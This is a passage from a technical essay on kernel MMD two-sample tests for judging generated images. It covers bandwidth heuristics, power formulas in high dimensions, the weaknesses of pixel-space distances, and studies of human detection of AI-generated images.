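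The kernel formula explains both effects. Noise alone now puts two copies of the same image about 28 units apart, more than five bandwidths, and reduces their similarity to about e⁻¹⁶. This reduction matters only because it varies at random from pair to pair. It typically varies by a factor of about ten for images of 10 × 10 pixels and by less than two for 40 × 40, where the noise averages out better.

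### The median heuristic

The usual way to stay between the extremes is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of samples. Its origin is unclear. Many papers cite a 2002 textbook by Schölkopf and Smola for it, but Garreau and colleagues note that the heuristic does not appear there. The earliest use they know of is in a 2009 paper by Sriperumbudur and colleagues on choosing a kernel.

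Definitions of the median heuristic also vary. Garreau and colleagues halve the median squared distance before taking the square root, which on CelebA would give a bandwidth of about 57 instead of 80. *Gram-MMD* (2026), which proposes an image realism score, takes the median within the reference set alone. This is harmless for a score, but in a permutation test it would make the bandwidth depend on which images belong to which set. The test's false positive rate could then exceed its nominal level unless the tester recomputed the bandwidth after every shuffle.

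Theory supports the heuristic when the two distributions differ in their means. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) studies a faster version of the test and finds that its power against these differences does not depend on the bandwidth, as long as σ grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions. Smaller bandwidths typically do worse. The median distance grows at this rate. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) proves its main theorem under a slightly stricter condition, for which the median is a borderline case, but its experiments suggest that the median is wide enough. The wide-bandwidth expansion also supports using a wide kernel when the means differ, because its leading term measures that difference.

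Other differences are easier to detect with narrower kernels. Garreau and colleagues took pairs of one-dimensional normal distributions and compared the median bandwidth with the one that maximizes an estimate of power. When the means were far apart, the two bandwidths were almost identical, though the researchers could not explain why. When the variances differed, the median bandwidth was too large. They suspect it is too large for many tasks in which the two distributions are not well separated. A good generator's images are not well separated from real ones, so the median bandwidth is likely to do worse as generators improve.

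### Differences smaller than the overall spread

According to Sutherland and colleagues, the median heuristic fails when P and Q differ on a scale unlike that of their overall variation. They demonstrate this with a data set called Blobs. P consists of 25 round clusters in the plane, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres lie 10 apart on a 5 × 5 grid. Q has the same grid, but its clusters are stretched along a diagonal. In one version, the variance along the long axis is six times that along the short one. They drew 500 points from each distribution, computed the MMD with 30 different bandwidths, and repeated this 100 times. The heuristic always chose too large a bandwidth.

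Most pairs of points come from different clusters, so the median distance is about 24, while a cluster's shape is visible only at distances of a few units. P and Q have the same mean and total variance. For the six-to-one version, the wide-bandwidth formula gives an MMD² below two millionths at σ = 24, and the chance variation in its estimate, with 500 points from each distribution, is several hundred times larger. The test therefore has almost no power at that bandwidth, even though the difference is obvious in a plot of the points.

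The effect is milder with images. Sutherland and colleagues compared real MNIST digits with digits from a GAN. Human annotators could tell the GAN's digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time. The researchers first rounded every pixel to black or white to remove artefacts that made the test trivial. The median bandwidth was five times the one they found by maximizing estimated power. At level 0.01, the test had 42% power with the median bandwidth and 57% with the smaller one.

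Cheng and Xie created a difference of known size in MNIST. They compared 6,000 randomly chosen digits with 5,990 others, of which about 150 (2.5%) came from a single group of similar 1s and the rest from the whole collection. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the median heuristic gave a bandwidth of 10.2, which they compared with a bandwidth of 2.7. At 2.7, the statistic lay much more clearly outside its chance distribution, and the witness function matched the region of the added 1s more closely. They ran this comparison on only one pair of sets, so it doesn't estimate the test's power.

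On the same pixel scale, all six bandwidths in Li and colleagues' GMMN kernel mixture lie below the median. McCarty's MNIST kernel imitated that mixture, while the CelebA kernel had only one bandwidth. The two experiments therefore differed in how much weight they gave to close pairs, as well as in their images, and this may have contributed to their different results.

A bandwidth can also be too small. *Gaussian Approximation for High-Dimensional Weighted and Two-Sample U-statistics with Size-Dependent Kernels* (2025) explains that the right bandwidth depends on how smooth the difference between P and Q is, which the tester does not know in advance. On network features of music and audio, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the test detected certain covariance changes in nearly every run at bandwidths between about 0.22 and 0.32 times the median distance, but at a tenth of the median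 it missed even most shifts in the mean.

### Data with more than one scale

Even the best single bandwidth may be a poor compromise. A Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two points, so it treats every region alike. Liu and colleagues used a version of Blobs with nine clusters, in which each cluster of Q has a different shape. They conclude that any single bandwidth is suboptimal when the data are denser in some regions than in others, or vary in different directions in different places. MNIST has this problem because two 1s usually lie much closer together than two 8s, so a bandwidth narrow enough to resolve the variation among 1s leaves most 8s without neighbours.

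A mixture of bandwidths is a partial remedy. MMD² is linear in the kernel, so the MMD² of a sum of kernels is the sum of their separate MMD² values. A difference that shows up at any one bandwidth adds to the total, but every kernel also adds chance variation, even those that hardly respond to the difference. The kernels contribute unequally. In Li and colleagues' mixture, the two widest kernels supply about 90% of the similarity between digits at the median distance, while all six contribute noticeably for pairs at distance 3. The mixture still cannot adapt to the local shape of the data, because it is the same everywhere.

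A kernel with heavier tails does not necessarily have more power. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) reports simulations in which the Gaussian kernel had more power than a Laplace kernel or a rational quadratic kernel. The rational quadratic kernel has the same form as McCarty's MNIST kernel and is equivalent to a mixture of Gaussians with a continuous range of bandwidths.

Changing the way the kernel measures distance can make a larger difference. One kind of Laplace kernel adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixels:

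k(x, y) = exp(−Σᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ| / s),

where s plays the part of the bandwidth. For large s, the same kind of expansion as before gives

MMD² ≈ (2/s) · Σᵢ ∫ (Fᵢ(t) − Gᵢ(t))² dt,

where Fᵢ(t) is the proportion of images from P in which pixel i has a value of at most t, and Gᵢ(t) is the same proportion for Q. The leading term is zero only if every pixel has the same distribution of values in both sets. For the Gaussian kernel, it is already zero if every pixel has the same mean.

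For example, suppose a pixel equals 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability in real images. In generated images, it equals 0.5 with probability 3/4, and 0 or 1 with probability 1/8 each. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1/16 in both cases. With a wide Gaussian kernel, this difference contributes only at order 1/σ⁸, but with the Laplace kernel it contributes to the leading term.

*Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for high-dimensional data with limited samples. Tests based on Euclidean distance mainly detect differences in the mean and variance of individual coordinates, and the paper recommends summed absolute differences because they also reveal other changes in a coordinate's distribution. On network features of images, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's Laplace kernel detected a covariance change in all 20 runs with summed absolute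 differences and in 5 of 20 with Euclidean distance.

In the high-dimensional setting of the 2019 paper, however, none of these tests can detect differences beyond the distributions of single coordinates. As an extreme example, suppose someone made new images by taking each pixel from a different, randomly chosen photograph. Every pixel would keep its distribution of values, so the leading term of the Laplace kernel's MMD² would be zero, but the fine detail of the faces would be gone.

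## How sample size and dimension limit power

At any bandwidth, the power of the MMD test depends on how large the true MMD² is compared with the chance variation in its estimate. This variation has two sources, which shrink at different rates as the number of images grows.

### A formula for power

With n images on each side, Liu and colleagues use an unbiased estimate that is the average, over all i ≠ j, of

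g_j(x_i) − g_j(y_i), where g_j(t) = k(t, x_j) − k(t, y_j).

The expected value of each term is MMD². The terms are related through their average over x_j and y_j with x_i and y_i held fixed. This average is f*(x_i) − f*(y_i), where f* is the witness function before scaling.

If P = Q, the witness function is zero everywhere, so this average is zero for any x_i and y_i. Two terms are then uncorrelated even when they share an image. There are n(n − 1)/2 distinct terms, so the standard deviation of the average over all terms shrinks as 1/n. The rejection threshold shrinks at the same rate and is about r/n, where r depends on the distribution, the kernel and the level.

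If P and Q differ, f* varies from image to image, and terms that share an image are correlated. Each image now adds its own random amount to the estimate. The average of n such amounts has a standard deviation that shrinks only as 1/√n, so for large n it outweighs the first kind of variation. The estimate is then approximately normal, with mean MMD² and standard deviation s/√n, where

s² = 4 [Var f*(x) + Var f*(y)].

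The test rejects when the estimate exceeds r/n. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD²/s − r/(√n · s) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As n grows, the first term increases without limit and the second vanishes, so the power tends to 1. This is the consistency of the test. The ratio MMD²/s sets the pace, and some methods for choosing a kernel maximize it.

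The two terms cancel when n = r/MMD², and the power is then one half. Consistency guarantees that this sample size is finite, but the definition of a characteristic kernel sets no upper bound on it. If MMD² is a hundred times smaller and r is the same, the test needs a hundred times as many images to reach the same power.

Sutherland and colleagues note that both terms matter when n is small relative to the difference. The normal approximation is also less accurate there. As P and Q approach each other, the witness function flattens and s tends to zero, so the 1/n variation is no longer negligible. The formula therefore has to include both terms when the generator is nearly right.

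### A difference between average images

*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* derives such a formula for the case where two distributions differ only in their means and the kernel is much wider than the distances between samples. The MMD² estimate is then nearly proportional to an estimate of ‖δ‖², where δ is the difference between the two average images.

Let Σ be the covariance table that both distributions share, and let D_i = x_i − y_i. Each D_i has mean δ and covariance 2Σ, and the estimate of ‖δ‖² is the average inner product of D_i and D_j over all i ≠ j. When δ = 0, each inner product has variance 4 tr Σ², where tr Σ² is the sum of the squared entries of Σ. The average over n(n − 1)/2 products therefore has variance of about 8 tr Σ²/n². A nonzero δ adds 8 δᵀΣδ/n. As long as δ is small, the first part dominates, and at level 0.05

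power ≈ Φ( n‖δ‖²/√(8 tr Σ²) − 1.645 ).

A power of 0.9 requires a ratio of 1.645 + 1.282 ≈ 2.93. If the pixels are independent and each has variance 1, tr Σ² equals the number of pixels d, so n‖δ‖² must be 2.93 × √(8d). Including the second part of the variance raises this value slightly, and the table gives both values. The last two columns use the larger value with n = 1,000 and give the shift, measured in standard deviations of a pixel.

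| Pixels | n‖δ‖², simple formula | n‖δ‖², full formula | Shift needed if only one pixel differs | Shift needed if all pixels differ equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 232 | 247 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| 12,288 | 918 | 933 | 0.97 | 0.009 |

An image the size of a CelebA face has about 16 times as many pixels as one the size of an MNIST digit, and the required n‖δ‖² is about four times as large. A tester who knew which pixel differed could compare its average in the two sets and would need an n‖δ‖² of only 17. The rest is needed because the tester doesn't know which pixels differ. For normal distributions with independent pixels of equal variance, the paper proves that no test can guarantee more power than the MMD against all mean differences of a given size.

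The paper's simulations used between 40 and 200 dimensions and drew as many samples from each distribution as there were dimensions. For shifted normal, Laplace and beta distributions and for a mixture of normals, the Gaussian-kernel test had the same power as a test designed only to compare means.

### Real images vary in few directions

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and a change in lighting alters thousands of them together. Most of the variance therefore lies in a few directions. A useful measure is the effective number of directions, (tr Σ)²/tr Σ², where tr Σ is the total variance. It equals d for independent pixels of equal variance and 1 if all the images lie along a single line. In terms of this number, a power of 0.9 requires

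n‖δ‖² ≈ 8.3 × total variance / √(effective number of directions).

On CelebA, the median distance of 80 implies a total variance of about 3,200. If all 12,288 directions contributed equally, 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 grey levels (out of 255) between the average faces at a typical pixel. If the effective number of directions were 10, a value chosen only for illustration, the difference would have to be about 3.3 grey levels, and larger still along a direction in which faces already vary a lot. A generator trained for 9,000 steps to reduce the MMD could well match the average face more closely than that.

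Faults in directions with little variance are even easier to miss. Suppose photographs have a standard deviation of only 0.1 in a direction that corresponds to fine texture, and all the generated images are shifted by 0.5 in that direction. A test of that direction alone would need a handful of images, because the shift is five standard deviations. But the MMD test, with an effective number of 10, would need about 33,000 images on each side, because ‖δ‖² is only 0.25 and variation in lighting, pose and background masks the shift.

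Hotelling's test, the classical test for a difference in means, avoids this problem by measuring each direction in units of its own standard deviation. This requires inverting the estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible with 2,000 images of 12,288 pixels each. Even with slightly more samples than dimensions, the estimate is so poor that the power falls to the test's significance level.

These figures are only a rough guide to McCarty's experiment. The theorem requires 2σ² to be much larger than the squared median distance, but McCarty's bandwidth of 40 makes 2σ² equal to 3,200, and the squared median distance on CelebA is 6,400. The theorem also requires that no small group of directions dominate the variance. If one direction dominates, the chance distribution becomes skewed, and the 5% threshold moves from 1.64 standard deviations to about 2.01. The permutation test adjusts to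 this automatically, but its power is lower than the formula predicts. The paper simulated data with unequal variances, but the effective number of directions in that data was still about a quarter of the number of dimensions.

### When more dimensions reduce power

Some earlier simulations seemed to show that the MMD test copes well with high dimensions. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) attribute this to how the simulated difference changed with the dimension. Suppose P is a normal distribution centred at the origin and Q is the same distribution with a different centre. If the centre of Q is at 1 in one dimension, it could be at (1, 0, …, 0) or at (1, 1, …, 1) in d dimensions. Gretton and colleagues used the second option and found that power changed only slowly as the dimension grew. But the squared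 distance between the two centres is then d, so each added dimension makes the problem easier.

Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant instead, a standard measure of how easily two known distributions can be told apart from samples. For normal distributions with unit variances, it is half the squared distance between the means. The first option keeps it constant. In simulations of this kind, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, from 1 to d. The median bandwidth worked best for normal distributions with different means, but larger ones worked better for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel. Power also fell when the two distributions had the same mean but differed in the variance of a single coordinate.

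They also attribute the optimism to confusing estimating the MMD with testing whether it is zero. The estimation error has an upper bound that does not depend on the dimension. At the median bandwidth, however, the MMD² for a fixed shift falls as 1/d. For a shift of one standard deviation in 12,288 dimensions, it is about 0.00003, so someone who always guessed zero would have a tiny estimation error but no power. The chance variation in the estimate falls only as 1/√d, so the ratio of the MMD² to that variation also falls as 1/√d.

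Holding the divergence constant is a sensible way to compare simulations, but it does not describe what happens when an image gets more pixels. Copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 square quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles every distance between images. The median bandwidth also doubles, so the kernel values and the p-value stay the same. A count of 12,288 pixels therefore cannot by itself explain the failure on faces. Power depends on how many directions the images vary in and how much of the difference between real and generated images lies in each.

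### Means, covariances and higher moments

A wide kernel detects differences between average images most easily. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* also considers other differences, in two settings: the number of dimensions grows while the sample size stays fixed, or both grow but the dimensions grow much faster. In both settings, the power of the Gaussian MMD test tends to 1 if the average squared difference in pixel means, or the average difference in pixel variances, stays away from zero. When the sample size also grows and the differences in means and variances are both small enough, the power is no higher than the level of the test.

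Two of the paper's simulations use images whose pixels are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the real images, all pixels are independent. In one version of the generated images, the pixels come in identical pairs. In the other, they come in triples, where the third pixel is 1 exactly when the first two are equal. Any two pixels in a triple are independent, so the pattern is visible only in all three together. With 70 samples in one set, 30 in the other and 500 dimensions, the results agreed with the theory, which predicts a large loss of power for the pairs and no power above the significance level for the triples.

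The kernel averages for these images have exact formulas, so we can estimate how many images the test needs. The next table gives the number needed in each sample for a power of 0.9 at the median bandwidth, when every pixel belongs to a pair or a triple.

| Pattern in the generated images | 784 pixels | 12,288 pixels | Growth with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pairs | about 1,000 | about 4,100 | √d |
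| Triples | about 2.2 million | about 135 million | d^(3/2) |

With 1,000 images in each sample, the test would probably detect the pairs in images the size of MNIST digits, but its power would be only about 0.18 in images the size of CelebA faces. It could not reliably detect the triples at either size.

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* finds the same growth rates for a much wider class of distributions. If the total number of samples N grows more slowly than √d, the test detects differences in the means and the total variance. If N grows more slowly than d^(3/2), it mainly detects differences in means and covariances. N must grow faster still for the test to detect differences in the averages of products of three and four pixels, and faster again for five and six. McCarty's face test had N = 2,000, which is between √d (111) and d^(3/2) (about 1.4 million). Taken at face value,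 the result implies that this test could detect only differences in means and covariances. It would miss everything that distinguishes a photograph from a random draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.

However, neither theory fits the face test well. The first requires the product of the two sample sizes to be much smaller than the number of dimensions, but 1,000 × 1,000 is about 80 times 12,288. It also assumes that only pixels close to each other are strongly dependent. The second allows larger samples but assumes that the variance in any one direction stays bounded as the number of pixels grows. This assumption fails if something like lighting affects most of the image, because the variance in the direction of that effect then grows with the number of pixels.

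When only a few directions are important, the test can detect differences in higher moments along them with far fewer samples than the theory suggests. The theories are more convincing for the remaining detail, which is spread over thousands of directions and contributes little to any distance. They also help explain why detecting covariance differences can require large samples. On network features of images, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the median-bandwidth test detected one such difference in 3 of 20 runs with 780 samples on each side, and in every run with 10,000 or more.

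### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Cheng and Xie reach a more favourable conclusion by assuming that images lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, inside pixel space. For example, pictures of one object rotated by different angles lie on a closed curve, however many pixels they have. The number of directions along the surface is called its intrinsic dimension, which is 1 for a curve. Cheng and Xie prove that the test's power depends on the intrinsic dimension, not the number of pixels.

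Their theorem covers two distributions with densities on the same bounded surface. For the smoothest densities that their analysis takes advantage of, those whose slopes change gradually, the test is powerful once n exceeds a constant times

Δ^(−2 − q/4),

where Δ is the squared difference between the two densities, integrated over the surface, and q is the intrinsic dimension. The bandwidth has to shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(q + 8)). Halving Δ multiplies this sample size by about 5 when q = 1, by 23 when q = 10 and by 128 when q = 20. The theorem therefore removes the number of pixels from the problem, but a high intrinsic dimension is still expensive.

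The result also holds when random noise in every pixel moves the images off the surface, provided the noise's standard deviation is below a constant times σ/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For McCarty's bandwidth of σ = 40, σ/√d is 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 46 grey levels, so ordinary camera noise would not be a problem unless the constant is very small. In experiments with rotated images, Cheng and Xie found that the test kept its power as they increased the resolution and that small amounts of noise made little difference.

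It is less clear that generated faces meet the theorem's conditions. McCarty's face generator turns 100 random numbers into an image, so its output lies on a surface of at most 100 dimensions. Photographs may not lie on the same surface, and the bizarre artefacts in some generated faces suggest that they do not. A kernel narrower than the gap between two separate surfaces may make the two sets easier to tell apart, but the theorem does not cover that case. If the intrinsic dimension is near 100, the exponent in the formula is about 27, which makes the guarantee useless for any realistic number of images.

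The result shows that a kernel test on 12,288 pixels can work well when the images vary in only one or two ways, so the number of pixels alone does not explain the failure on faces. Faces vary in many more ways, and McCarty's bandwidth was not chosen to detect fine differences between two densities on a surface.

### What cheaper estimates lose

More images increase the power under all of these theories, but the computation for the full estimate grows with the square of their number. With 1,000 images on each side, there are about two million distances to compute, each over 12,288 pixels, which takes a modern processor seconds. With 20,000 on each side, the table of kernel values has 1.6 billion entries and fills 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. The shuffles add little time. With 2,000 samples on each side, Sutherland and colleagues computed 200 shuffles in 12 seconds on a single processor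 thread, not counting the kernel values. Time and memory are therefore no obstacle to testing several thousand faces.

For larger collections, a tester can split the data into B blocks, estimate the MMD² in each, and average the results. This divides the number of kernel values by B. For small mean differences, *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* shows that it also divides the signal-to-noise ratio by √B. With the smallest blocks, of two samples from each side, computation grows only in proportion to the sample size n, but the signal-to-noise ratio grows as √n instead of n. All 200,000 CelebA photographs would then give about as much power as 450 in the full test. The loss disappears only when the difference is so large that extra power is hardly needed.

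For small differences, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the square root of the computing time, however the tester divides the data. To match the power of the full test on 1,000 images, the linear-time version needs about a million images and computes roughly as many kernel values as the full test. It saves memory instead, because it can process images as they arrive. Using more images to save memory is reasonable when the supply is unlimited, as it is for generated images but not for photographs.

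## What viewers notice and what pixel distances measure

A viewer can often tell at a glance that a face is generated. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, ran an online experiment in which participants judged whether single pictures of people were photographs or generated images. With one second per picture, they were right 72% of the time. They had no labelled photographs for comparison, but they knew from a lifetime of looking at people roughly how skin, teeth and hands should appear.

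A kernel two-sample test's only information about real faces is the set of photographs, which it uses only through pairwise distances. Suppose we run the test on one suspect image and 1,000 photographs. There are 1,001 ways to choose which image stands alone, and the MMD estimate is largest for the image with the lowest total similarity to the others. At level 0.05, the test rejects only if the suspect is among the 50 images least similar to the rest. A face with three eyes but ordinary lighting and background would probably not be among them, while a genuine photograph with an unusually bright background might be.

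### A face moved by one pixel

This drawing has 12 × 12 pixels, each with the value 1 where there is ink and 0 elsewhere.

```
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . # # # # # # . . .
. . # . . . . . . # . .
. # . . . . . . . . # .
. # . . # . . # . . # .
. # . . # . . # . . # .
. # . . . . . . . . # .
. # . . # . . # . . # .
. # . . . # # . . . # .
. . # . . . . . . # . .
. . . # # # # # # . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
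```

The table compares the drawing with five altered versions. The blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of the value of each horizontal neighbour. For the other changes, the squared distance is the number of pixels that differ.

| Change | Squared distance | Distance | Gaussian kernel, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eye erased | 2 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| Both eyes and the mouth erased | 8 | 2.8 | 0.85 |
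| Blurred sideways | 9 | 3.0 | 0.84 |
| Everything erased | 36 | 6.0 | 0.49 |
| Shifted one pixel to the right | 50 | 7.1 | 0.37 |

By this measure, the shifted face is further from the original than a blank image is. The drawing has 25 horizontal runs of ink, and the shift adds a pixel at one end of each run and removes one at the other.

Thin lines exaggerate the effect. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a blank image would be much further from the original than a shifted one. But for any picture on a plain background, the blurred image is at most half as far from the original as a copy shifted by one pixel. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the blurred image is half the original plus a quarter of a copy shifted left and a quarter of a copy shifted right.

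A rough estimate for photographs the size of McCarty's also puts a one-pixel shift farther from the original than a painted-over eye. The total variance of CelebA is about 3,200. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, a value chosen for illustration, the shift produces a squared distance of about 2 × 0.05 × 3,200 = 320. Painting over an eye might change 40 pixels, or 120 colour values, by 0.5 each, which gives a squared distance of 30. At McCarty's bandwidth of 40, the similarity to the original is 0.90 after the shift and 0.99 after the damage to the eye.

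Sensitivity to position also affects comparisons between whole sets of images. In *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) compared 2,000 real images from CelebA with 2,000 others from the same collection, after shifting some of the second set by up to four pixels or rotating them by up to 15 degrees. Every distance they computed on pixels, including the MMD, indicated that the altered images came from a different distribution. This is strictly correct, because CelebA's faces are centred and upright and the altered ones are not, but few users of a generator would care about a shift of a few pixels.

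Damage to an eye affects the test mainly through the average image. Suppose every generated face has the same eye painted over, and the squared distance between the average real and generated images is 30. With an effective number of directions of 10, as before, the wide-kernel formula gives a power close to 1 for 1,000 images on each side. If only a quarter of the faces have the damage, the average moves a quarter as far, the squared distance falls to 1.9, and the power drops to about 0.16. This calculation leaves out the smaller contribution from covariances. A viewer who looked at ten of these faces would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one with the eye painted over.

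### Digits that people accepted and the test rejected

The opposite also happens. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) trained a GAN on MNIST and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to tell its digits from real ones. The workers' 2,000 votes gave the 52.4% accuracy mentioned earlier. Researchers at the team's own institution could not find any telltale artefacts either. The paper describes the digits as "completely indistinguishable from dataset images".

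The votes do not quite support that description. If they were independent, 52.4% of 2,000 would be 2.1 standard errors above 50%, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. Votes from the same worker are probably not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this, but it still suggests a small visible difference.

For their MMD tests, Sutherland and colleagues trained this kind of GAN themselves with the original code and kept the best of several runs, so the workers had not judged these digits. Rounding the pixels to black or white hardly changed how the digits looked. The team ran 100 tests with each of three kernels, the two Gaussian kernels already compared and a new one.

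| Kernel | Power at level 0.01 | p-values in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, median bandwidth | 42% | exactly 1.000 in three tests |
| Gaussian, bandwidth chosen for power | 57% | 0.135 at worst |
| Gaussian with a weight for each pixel | 100% | 0.000 in 98 tests, 0.001 in two |

The third kernel multiplies each pixel by its own weight before computing distances, with the weights chosen on separate images to maximize the test's estimated power. A p-value of 0.000 means that none of the 1,000 shuffles produced a statistic as large as the original. The MMD was small even with this kernel, but its chance variation was smaller.

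The weights showed that the generated digits differed from real ones around the outside of the image and along a vertical line in the centre. The outer pixels are almost always blank in MNIST, so they contribute little to the distance between two digits, and an unweighted kernel makes little use of them. Suppose one such pixel has ink in 2% of generated digits and in no real ones. In a sample of 1,000 digits from each source, about 20 generated digits would have ink there, and a random shuffle would put all 20 in the generated set only about once in a million times. But this fault adds only 0.0004 to the squared distance between the average images. The median distance on MNIST implies a total variance of about 52. If we also assume that the effective number of directions is 30, a test with an unweighted wide kernel would need about 200,000 digits from each source to detect the fault with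 a power of 0.9.

The witness function also showed that the GAN drew slightly too many slanted strokes, like a "/", and too few vertical 1s. The researchers used a digit classifier to sort the real and generated images into the ten classes and found no difference in the proportions, so the GAN was not drawing too few 1s overall. Sutherland and colleagues think people would have great difficulty noticing the imbalance, because each slanted stroke was a plausible digit.

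### Realistic images and equal distributions

Viewers judge something different from what two-sample tests measure. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) defines an image as realistic if it is a plausible draw from the distribution of real images. A high probability is not enough to make an image plausible. Ten heads in a row are as probable as any other sequence of ten fair coin tosses, but they look suspicious because a simple alternative, a coin that always lands heads, explains them better. For a photograph, the alternative might be heavy compression, which leaves visible blocks.

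The proposed measure of how unrealistic an image x is combines both ideas:

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. U is large when an image is improbable among real ones but has a short description. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is a standard for judging practical methods. It also requires the real distribution P, or a good model of it, while the MMD needs only samples. Theis considers it reasonable to assume access to such a model, given the quality of today's generators.

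The two questions become more similar as an observer sees more images. A score for single images gives a face the same rating however often the generator repeats it. A distance between distributions corresponds to an observer who has seen infinitely many images from each. People are somewhere in between, because they would soon notice a generator that produced the same realistic face every time. A distance of zero would satisfy any observer, but Theis points out that most practical uses require less, because people see only one or a few images.

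The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of images, makes this connection exact. If half the images are real, an ideal observer who judges them one at a time is right with probability

1/2 + (total variation distance)/2.

Suppose a generator draws slanted strokes 2 percentage points too often and vertical 1s 2 points too rarely, but is otherwise perfect. The total variation distance is 0.02, so even the best possible judge, shown one digit at a time, would correctly label it as real or generated only 51% of the time. But if each kind of stroke made up about 5% of the digits, someone who counted both kinds in 1,000 digits from each source would detect the difference about 88% of the time at significance level 0.05.

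The formula also gives a lower limit on the distance from an observer's accuracy. The workers' 52.4% on MNIST implies a total variation distance of at least 0.048, but the true value could be much larger. In the same project, workers identified 78.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which implies a distance of at least 0.57, while the researchers identified over 95%, which implies at least 0.90. Salimans and colleagues suggest that the workers may have been less familiar with the images or less motivated. They also report that results changed drastically when workers received feedback on their mistakes. Low human accuracy, like a test's failure to reject, may therefore reflect the judge's limits more than the generator's quality.

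### What visual inspection misses

People looking through a generator's output easily spot images that don't belong, but they have trouble noticing which images are missing. Sutherland and colleagues expect viewers to recognize a generator whose output is too varied, but not one that produces only the most common kinds of image. Choosing between generators by eye therefore favours those with too little variety. Xu and colleagues found signs that typical GANs merge several kinds of image into a few, and they also doubt that human evaluation can detect this effectively.

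Visual inspection is an equally weak test for copying. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) point out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a lookup table of training images produces convincing samples. Researchers often try to rule out copying by showing each generated image next to its nearest neighbour in the training set, usually found by Euclidean distance between pixels. A generator that stored slightly shifted training images would easily pass this check, because a small shift can change which image is nearest. Theis and colleagues cut a 28 × 28 window from each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels. In one of their examples, a two-pixel shift made a different training image the nearest neighbour, although the picture had hardly changed.

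A viewer might instead look for repeats, but this takes many images. If a generator can produce only 10,000 different faces, all equally often, 100 samples have only a 39% chance of containing a repeat. A two-sample test on new photographs does not solve the problem either, because no such test has much power against a large enough lookup table.

Some measures of a whole distribution have the opposite weakness and miss faults that are obvious in single images. One common measure is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigns to real images outside its training set. Theis and colleagues consider a model that uses a good generator 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. A viewer would reject this model after one or two samples. But its density at any image is at least a hundredth of the good generator's, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most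 log 100, or about 4.6. This drop is negligible because log-likelihoods on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands between models.

### How well people detect generated images

In recent studies, people's accuracy at telling generated images from real ones ranged from near chance to about 85%. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online game played in August 2024. Players were right 62% of the time. They did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes, and the three images that fooled them most often were real photographs.

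Two studies of newer generators, both using pictures of people, reached very different results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found an accuracy of 54% among 165 users who judged images from Midjourney v7. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) found an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 adults who judged portraits produced by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025.

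The selection of images probably explains much of the gap. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, to test people on the hardest cases. Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of such selection by taking 39 of their own hand-picked images and generating at least 11 more from each prompt, without choosing among them. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the others. When viewers had identified a hand-picked image as generated only 30% to 50% of the time, they did 31 percentage points better on the unselected images. Accuracy on hand-picked images therefore depends on both the generator and the person who chose the images, as would the result of a two-sample test on them.

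How well viewers recognize generated images also depends on what the images show. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that participants recognized 58% of generated images of everyday scenes but only 40% of those of more sensitive, high-stakes scenes. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, close-up portraits were harder to judge than full-length pictures, perhaps because they have plainer backgrounds and fewer places for mistakes.

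More viewing time helps people find those mistakes. Accuracy on generated images rose from 72% after one second to 82% after 20 seconds, while accuracy on real images stopped improving at about 77% after five seconds. In their comments, participants mostly mentioned anatomy, such as misshapen hands. When the researchers examined the harder generated images, the most common faults were in objects, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merged into a jacket. These faults appeared in 59% of the images, but only 21% of the comments mentioned them. They cover few pixels and appear in different places in different images, so they would also have little effect on a kernel test in pixel space.

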